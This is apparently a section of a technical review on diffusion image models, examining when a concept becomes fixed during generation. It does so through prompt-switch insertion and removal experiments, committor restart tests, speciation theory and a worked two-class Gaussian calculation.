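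Suppose τ50 for "baby" is 0.45 in the playground and 0.60 at the bus stop, and the reverse for "teenager". The average over the two concepts is then 0.525 in both scenes. A user who relies on that average to add a baby at the bus stop would switch too late for more than half the seeds.

Averages over ethnicity have the same problem. "Asian" can enter much later than some other ethnicities, and its curve differs between a chef in a kitchen and a doctor, so a single time for "ethnicity" may not describe any of these cases well.

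A grid with one crossing time for each age in each scene would keep this information. To measure the effect of a particular combination, we can take its crossing time, subtract the averages for its age and its scene, and add the overall average. In the invented example, the result is −0.075 for a baby in the playground and +0.075 for a baby at the bus stop. If the rule about unusual pairings is right, this number should rise with an independent rating of how unusual each combination is.

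## Night and morning, horse and truck: what it means for a concept to be locked

Sammani and colleagues say that age and gender "lock in" around the middle of generation, and style or weather earlier. They measured when a prompt switch stops adding these concepts, and from this they infer when the model "has already committed to a semantic interpretation". That inference goes beyond the measurement, because a switch can also fail when too little noise remains for any prompt to change the picture much, or when the network has mostly stopped using the text, as the attention maps in *eDiff-I* suggested for late steps.

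Two other experiments are relevant to the claim. One removes a concept already added to the picture, and the other continues generation several times from the same half-finished picture without changing the prompt.

### Taking the concept out again

Sammani and colleagues ran the switch in reverse on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. They started generation with the concept prompt, such as "a realistic photo of an old person", and switched to the base prompt partway through. The judge then checked whether the person was still old. They plotted the results for one pair of prompts per concept, averaged over 100 seeds.

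Concept Deletion Success is easy to misread. The paper first defines it as the chance that the switch removes the concept, but then plots the share of pictures in which the judge still finds the concept. A low score on the plot means that removal worked.

Removal failed considerably earlier in generation than insertion did, although the timing varied between concepts and the paper gives no crossing times. It offers two explanations. First, the concept prompt has "primed" the model from the first steps, which makes the concept harder to remove. Second, opposites such as night and morning behave differently from a concept that is simply present or absent. Because of these confounds, the paper keeps insertion as its main measure.

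Priming can't explain the difference by itself, because before an insertion the model has spent just as many steps building a picture without the concept. The two tests differ in whether the second prompt contradicts the unfinished picture. "A photo of a street at night" contradicts a half-finished street in daylight, so the network has to change the picture to match the prompt. The base prompt, "a photo of a street", already fits a half-finished street at night, because it doesn't mention the time of day.

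The pictures that Yi and colleagues finished without a caption fit this explanation, because there was no new caption in the later steps to undo what the earlier steps had produced.

Guidance probably makes the imbalance worse. After an insertion, the difference that guidance amplifies includes the new concept, so guidance pushes the image toward it. After a removal, the difference includes only what the base prompt names, such as a street or a park, so guidance doesn't specifically push the image away from the night or the horse.

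A closer mirror image would switch between two prompts that exclude each other:

| First prompt | Second prompt | What the switch tests |
|---|---|---|
| A street in the morning | A street at night | Adding night against an opposing picture |
| A street at night | A street in the morning | Removing night with an opposing prompt |
| A street at night | A street | Removing night with a silent prompt |

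If removal fails because the base prompt doesn't mention the time of day, switching to the morning prompt should still remove the night at times when switching to the plain street prompt no longer does. If priming is the cause, both switches should fail early. Measuring the three curves at six switching times with 100 seeds requires 1,800 pictures.

A horse has no opposite, and a phrase such as "without a horse" has the same problem with negation that led Sammani and colleagues to use negative guidance. An experimenter could turn on negative guidance for "horse" after the switch, or name something to take the horse's place, such as a bench.

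The removal test also needs its own seed filter, which Sammani and colleagues don't describe. If a seed produces a mountain under the plain landscape prompt, switching to that prompt can't remove the mountain, even before the first step, so including such seeds makes removal look harder than it is.

### Restarting without a new prompt

A more direct way to test whether a picture's outcome is settled is to pause generation, restart it many times from the same half-finished picture with fresh random noise, and count how often each outcome occurs. In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Khilar did this with EDM, an NVIDIA model trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Khilar tested a version that takes no prompt and isn't told which of the ten classes, such as airplane or frog, to draw.

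The share of restarts that end in a given class estimates the committor, a term from the study of rare transitions in chemistry and physics. If 11 of 12 restarts end as a horse, the estimated committor for "horse" is 11/12 and the image's class is nearly settled. If the restarts give three horses, five trucks and four frogs, the class is still undecided.

Khilar generated 320 pictures, paused each at 12 noise levels and restarted it 12 times from every pause, making 46,080 restarts in all. A separate classifier with 98.4% test accuracy labeled the class of each finished picture. Khilar counted a picture as decided at a noise level only if at least 11 of the 12 restarts from that level, and from each lower level, ended in the same class as the original picture.

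By this rule, whether the picture would show a vehicle or an animal was fixed in half the pictures by the time the noise fell to about 2.4, and the exact class was fixed in half by about 1.1. Noise here is the noise-to-signal ratio r from the comparison of models, which Khilar writes as σ. These values don't carry over to the latents of Stable Diffusion, because EDM works directly on pixels and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels.

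Khilar also pooled the restarts to find when each pair of classes separates. For example, among pictures that end as a horse or a truck, the cross-over rate is the share of restarts within the pair that land on the other class. The table gives the median noise level below which this rate stays under a chosen limit.

| Allowed cross-over rate | Vehicle or animal, e.g. truck or horse | Two vehicles | Two animals |
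|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 |

The order is the same in every row, with broad distinctions settling before fine ones. But the noise level for two animals more than triples between the strictest limit and the loosest, so even this direct test gives a single moment of decision only after we choose how much doubt to ignore. Each estimate also has some error because it uses only twelve restarts. At any one noise level, a picture with a true committor of 90% would pass the 11-of-12 rule about two times in three (calculated here).

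The test needs a stochastic sampler. With a deterministic one, all 12 restarts would give the same picture, and the committor would be 0 or 1 at every step, including the first, because the starting noise would already determine the class. The usual samplers for the Stable Diffusion models are deterministic, so the committor is never between 0 and 1 in an ordinary run with a fixed prompt.

If the model is perfect, the stochastic sampler exactly reverses the noising process, so each restart from a noisy picture samples from the clean pictures that could have produced it. The committor, the share of restarts that end in a horse, then equals the probability that the noisy picture was made from a picture of a horse. A classifier trained on noisy pictures can estimate the same probability from the data, and Khilar found that its estimates agreed well with the committor on average at every noise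 level.

The timing of a decision therefore depends largely on the data. EDM separated its classes much as noisy versions of real pictures do, except that it drew some classes too often and others too rarely. The classes in the older model of Ho and colleagues split later than the data would suggest, at about 80% of the noise level at which the data's classes did, even after a correction for the model's class proportions.

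These experiments cover one small data set and two model families, and use no text prompts. For a text-to-image model, the equivalent test would keep the prompt "a realistic photo of a person" and count how many restarts produce an old person. This would measure how settled the person's age is under that prompt, but not whether a different prompt could still change it.

### How a crowd of pictures splits

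Khilar's experiment follows theoretical work on when a model's possible outcomes separate. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) worked out this separation for data that form two round Gaussian clusters. At high noise, the half-finished pictures of both classes form a single cluster, and any of them can still end in either class. As the noise falls, a barrier grows between the two classes, and each picture becomes confined to one side. Biroli and colleagues call this change "speciation".

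Their rule for when the split happens uses Λ, the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. With two very different classes, this direction runs roughly from one to the other. The split happens when the added noise is large enough to blur that difference, at a noise-to-signal ratio of about √Λ.

They tested the rule by copying a partly generated picture, letting the two copies continue with independent noise and checking whether they ended in the same class. The share of pairs that did rose from 50% when the picture was copied at high noise to 100% at low noise, and the rule predicted the timing of this rise well on several image sets. For pandas and seashores, Λ was 3.05 at 16 by 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 by 32, so the larger pictures should split at about twice the noise. This fits Esser and colleagues' argument that larger pictures need more noise to hide the same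 content.

Biroli and colleagues expect the rule to hold for deterministic samplers too, because it depends only on the distribution of half-finished pictures at each noise level. But copying a half-finished picture is uninformative with such a sampler, because both copies take the same path. The distribution still splits in two, even though each picture's class was fixed from the start.

In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) used a test that works with either sampler. They start from a finished picture, add fresh noise up to a chosen level and denoise it again. Suppose the picture shows a brown cat. A little noise gives back a brown cat, a moderate amount gives a cat of some other colour, and a lot gives any picture. For data made of well-separated clusters, they proved that this middle range of noise levels exists if cats differ less from one another than from everything else. The range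 starts where there is enough noise to make brown cats hard to tell from other cats, and ends where cats start to become hard to tell from non-cats.

The theory doesn't give one definition of the split either. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026), which extends the theory, contrasts a definition based on the resting points of the sampler's motion with its own, which uses the curvature of the distribution of half-finished pictures. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same stages in models that denoise discrete symbols instead of continuous numbers.

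If one class is more common than the other, the single group drifts towards the common class, and the rare class appears later as a separate group. In one of Khilar's exactly solvable examples, an 80/20 mixture splits at 0.45 times the noise variance for equal classes, or about two-thirds of their noise level. Most concepts in a prompt-switching experiment are rare under the base prompt, so their split may come late for this reason alone.

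### A calculation with two classes

We can compare the three tests exactly in a simple case. The calculation is our own and doesn't come from any of the papers.

Reduce a picture to one number x that measures how much it looks like a horse rather than a truck. Trucks are centred on −μ and horses on +μ, and both classes have a Gaussian spread s. Adding noise of size σ widens each class to

R = √(s² + σ²)

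without moving its centre. The sampler is deterministic, the model is perfect, and there is no guidance. The judge says "horse" if the finished x is above zero.

Start with the prompt "truck". For a noisy x, the best guess at the clean picture is

x̂_0 = −μ + (s²/R²) · (x + μ)

and the sampler moves x towards it at the rate dx/dσ = (x − x̂_0)/σ, which works out to σ · (x + μ)/R². Since R itself changes at the rate σ/R, the ratio (x + μ)/R stays constant. A picture that starts one spread to the right of the truck centre therefore stays one spread to the right, while the spread itself shrinks from R to s. Each seed keeps a fixed score z, drawn from a standard bell curve, and its position is x = −μ + R·z.

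Now switch to "horse" at noise σ. The same rule applies around the new centre, where the picture's score is

(x − μ)/R = z − 2μ/R

When the noise reaches zero, the spread has shrunk to s, so the finished picture is

x_0 = μ + s · (z − 2μ/R) = μ · (1 − 2s/R) + s·z

The switch succeeds if x_0 is above zero. With Φ(y) for the chance that a standard normal number falls below y, the success rate is

Φ((μ/s) · (1 − 2s/R))

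It passes 50% where R = 2s, or σ = √3·s. Without the switch, the same seed would have ended at −μ + s·z, so the switch moves the picture a fraction 1 − s/R of the way from truck to horse, which is half at the 50% point. The crossing depends only on the spread within each class, not on how far apart the classes are. Each seed also has a single last moment at which the switch works, which is necessary for reading the success curve as a cumulative distribution.

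When no class is named and both are equally common, the distribution of half-finished pictures has one peak if R is at least μ and two if R is smaller. The distribution therefore splits at σ = √(μ² − s²).

For a restart without a class prompt, the committor is the probability of each class given x. For "horse" it is

1 / (1 + exp(−2μx/R²))

so a restart from the truck centre, x = −μ, gives a horse with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2μ²/R²)).

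The removal test starts with "horse" and switches to a neutral prompt that allows both classes equally. By symmetry, the deterministic sampler takes every x below zero to a truck and every x above zero to a horse. At noise σ, the pictures made under "horse" are centred on μ with spread R, so removal succeeds with probability Φ(−μ/R).

The table uses μ = 1 and s = 0.2, which gives two clearly separate classes. The crowd splits at σ = 0.98.

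| Noise σ | "Truck" to "horse" gives a horse | Neutral prompt removes the horse | Restart from the truck centre gives a horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | over 99.9% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.98 | 99.9% | 16% | 12% |
| 0.60 | 97% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 1.3% | 0.005% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 0.6% | 0.0004% |
| 0.20 | 2% | 0.02% | nearly 0 |

A picture can be almost certain to turn out one way under its original prompt and still change under a new one. At σ = 0.40, a picture at the truck centre will almost certainly become a truck if the prompt stays the same, with about one chance in 20,000 of becoming a horse. Changing the prompt at that point still gives a horse for 70% of seeds, including the seed at the centre.

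Some of the contrast comes from choosing a picture at the centre. Averaged over all the pictures that the truck prompt produces at σ = 0.40, a stochastic restart gives a horse 1.9% of the time, which is still far below 70%. These horses appear because a few of those pictures lie near the border.

Switching to a neutral prompt and continuing with a stochastic sampler is a restart, so the removal rate with that sampler equals the average restart rate. Adding fresh noise to a finished picture, as Li and Chen do, gives the same rate in this perfect model. Removal with a neutral prompt therefore measures how settled the picture is, while insertion measures how far a new instruction can move it.

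### Does the calculation match the real experiments?

Sammani and colleagues start with a neutral prompt instead of an opposing one such as "truck", and keep only the seeds that don't show the concept. In the two-class case this makes almost no difference. If the base prompt allows both classes and the filter keeps the seeds that end as trucks, the success rate is lower by only Φ(−μ/s), which is less than one in a million here.

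The neutral prompt in the table is less realistic because it gives a horse half the time, which caps removal at 50%. A horse in a park is much rarer. If the neutral prompt gives a horse only 1% of the time, removal starts near 99% and falls to 50% at σ = 0.75, while insertion still falls to 50% at σ = 0.35. At σ = 0.40, removal works 9% of the time. Removal therefore fails earlier than insertion, as Sammani and colleagues observed in real models, even though this model has no memory beyond the latent.

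Guidance would widen the gap in this example, assuming the empty prompt allows the same mixture as the neutral one. Under the neutral prompt, guidance then has no effect because the two predictions are identical. Under "horse", it pushes harder towards horses, which helps insertion but hinders removal by moving the latent further from the border before the switch.

The success rate also depends heavily on the judge. After a switch at σ = 0.40, the average finished picture has x_0 = 0.11, just on the horse side of the midpoint between the classes. A lenient judge calls most of these pictures horses, much as a judge might accept one of Olearo and colleagues' lion-shaped cats. Suppose a stricter judge accepts only pictures with x_0 above 0.6, which is two spreads below the horse centre. The success rate at σ = 0.40 then falls from 70% to 0.7%, and the 50% point moves from σ = 0.35 to 0.98. The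 new 50% point coincides with the σ at which the crowd splits, but only because the judge's cutoff is exactly two spreads from the centre.

So one could suspect that the gap between insertion and restarts comes from the lenient judge. The stochastic sampler shows that it doesn't. It replaces part of the old noise at every step, and the finished picture after a switch is then centred on

μ · (1 − 2s²/R²)

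with the same spread s. At σ = 0.40 this centre is 0.6, so even the strict judge accepts half the pictures, and the lenient one accepts 99.9%. A restart under the neutral prompt still almost never changes the class. With the lenient judge, the 50% point for insertion moves to σ = s = 0.2, compared with 0.35 for the deterministic sampler. A success curve therefore depends on the sampler as well as on the picture's state, even when the model is perfect.

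Insertion also does not always keep working after the decision. The crowd splits before insertion falls to 50% only if s is less than half of μ. With μ = 1 and s = 0.8, the classes overlap so much that 11% of finished horses fall on the truck side. Insertion drops to 50% at σ = 1.39, long before the crowd splits at σ = 0.6. A restart from the truck centre at σ = 1.39 still gives a horse 31% of the time. Broad, overlapping concepts such as age groups may resemble this case more than horses and trucks do.

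The success or failure of a switch therefore doesn't establish whether the picture's class was already determined. Switching can stop working before or after the class is determined, depending on how much pictures vary within a class and how far apart the classes are.

Unlike in this example, a real latent has thousands of dimensions, and concepts don't form neat Gaussian clusters. A real network also makes errors, takes a limited number of steps and may respond less to text late in generation, whereas the perfect model follows the prompt equally well throughout. The exact noise levels in the example therefore don't predict those in Stable Diffusion. But the example does show that "can no longer be inserted" doesn't necessarily mean "has been decided", since the inference fails even with a perfect model.

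A researcher could make the same comparison on a real model. For the street at night, they could run the base prompt from 100 seeds and save the latent at six noise levels. From each saved latent, one run would switch to the night prompt and 12 stochastic restarts would keep the base prompt. The switched run should also be stochastic, so that the sampler doesn't cause the difference. This takes 100 × 6 × 13 = 7,800 pictures, about one and a half times as many as a full success curve on a 50-step model.

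### Answers that stop changing and features that show early

Researchers also use "lock-in" for an intermediate answer that has stopped changing. In *LOCKR*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) gave mathematics problems to language models that write by diffusion, revising a whole draft over many steps. They recorded the current answer at every step. An answer counted as locked at the midpoint if it had stayed the same over the most recent half of the drafts so far. With 32 recorded steps, the last nine answers up to the midpoint had to be identical.

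The definition doesn't require the answer to be correct or to stay the same afterwards. Across five combinations of model and problem set, between 14.9% and 60.5% of generations had locked on a wrong answer by the midpoint. When their detector marked an answer as risky, Zhao and colleagues masked part of an earlier draft again and let the model continue, which raised overall accuracy by 2.2 to 5.4 percentage points. Some answers that looked settled could therefore still change after remasking.

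An image experiment could use the same definition without switching prompts. A program would decode the running guess x̂_0 at each step, have the judge classify whether the person is old, and record when the answer stops changing. This would probably come closest to what people mean when they ask when noise turns into a concept. But the early guesses are blurred averages of many possible pictures, so the judge's answer might stay at "no" for a long time because it can't yet recognise anything.

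A concept can also be readable inside the network before it is visible, as *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* found for composition. Sammani and colleagues point out that this work trained separate sparse autoencoders for different stages, and a concept need not be represented the same way in each. An apparent change in a feature over time may therefore reflect the switch between autoencoders as well as a change in the picture.

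The two-class example shows that a prompt switch can still change the finished class even when that class is fully predictable from x. Under the neutral prompt with a deterministic sampler, the sign of x predicts the finished class perfectly at every noise level, even in the starting noise. With a stochastic sampler, the sign of x at σ = 2 predicts the class correctly only 69% of the time, because later noise can still move x across the class boundary. With either sampler, switching to "horse" at σ = 2 succeeds for more than 99.9% of seeds.
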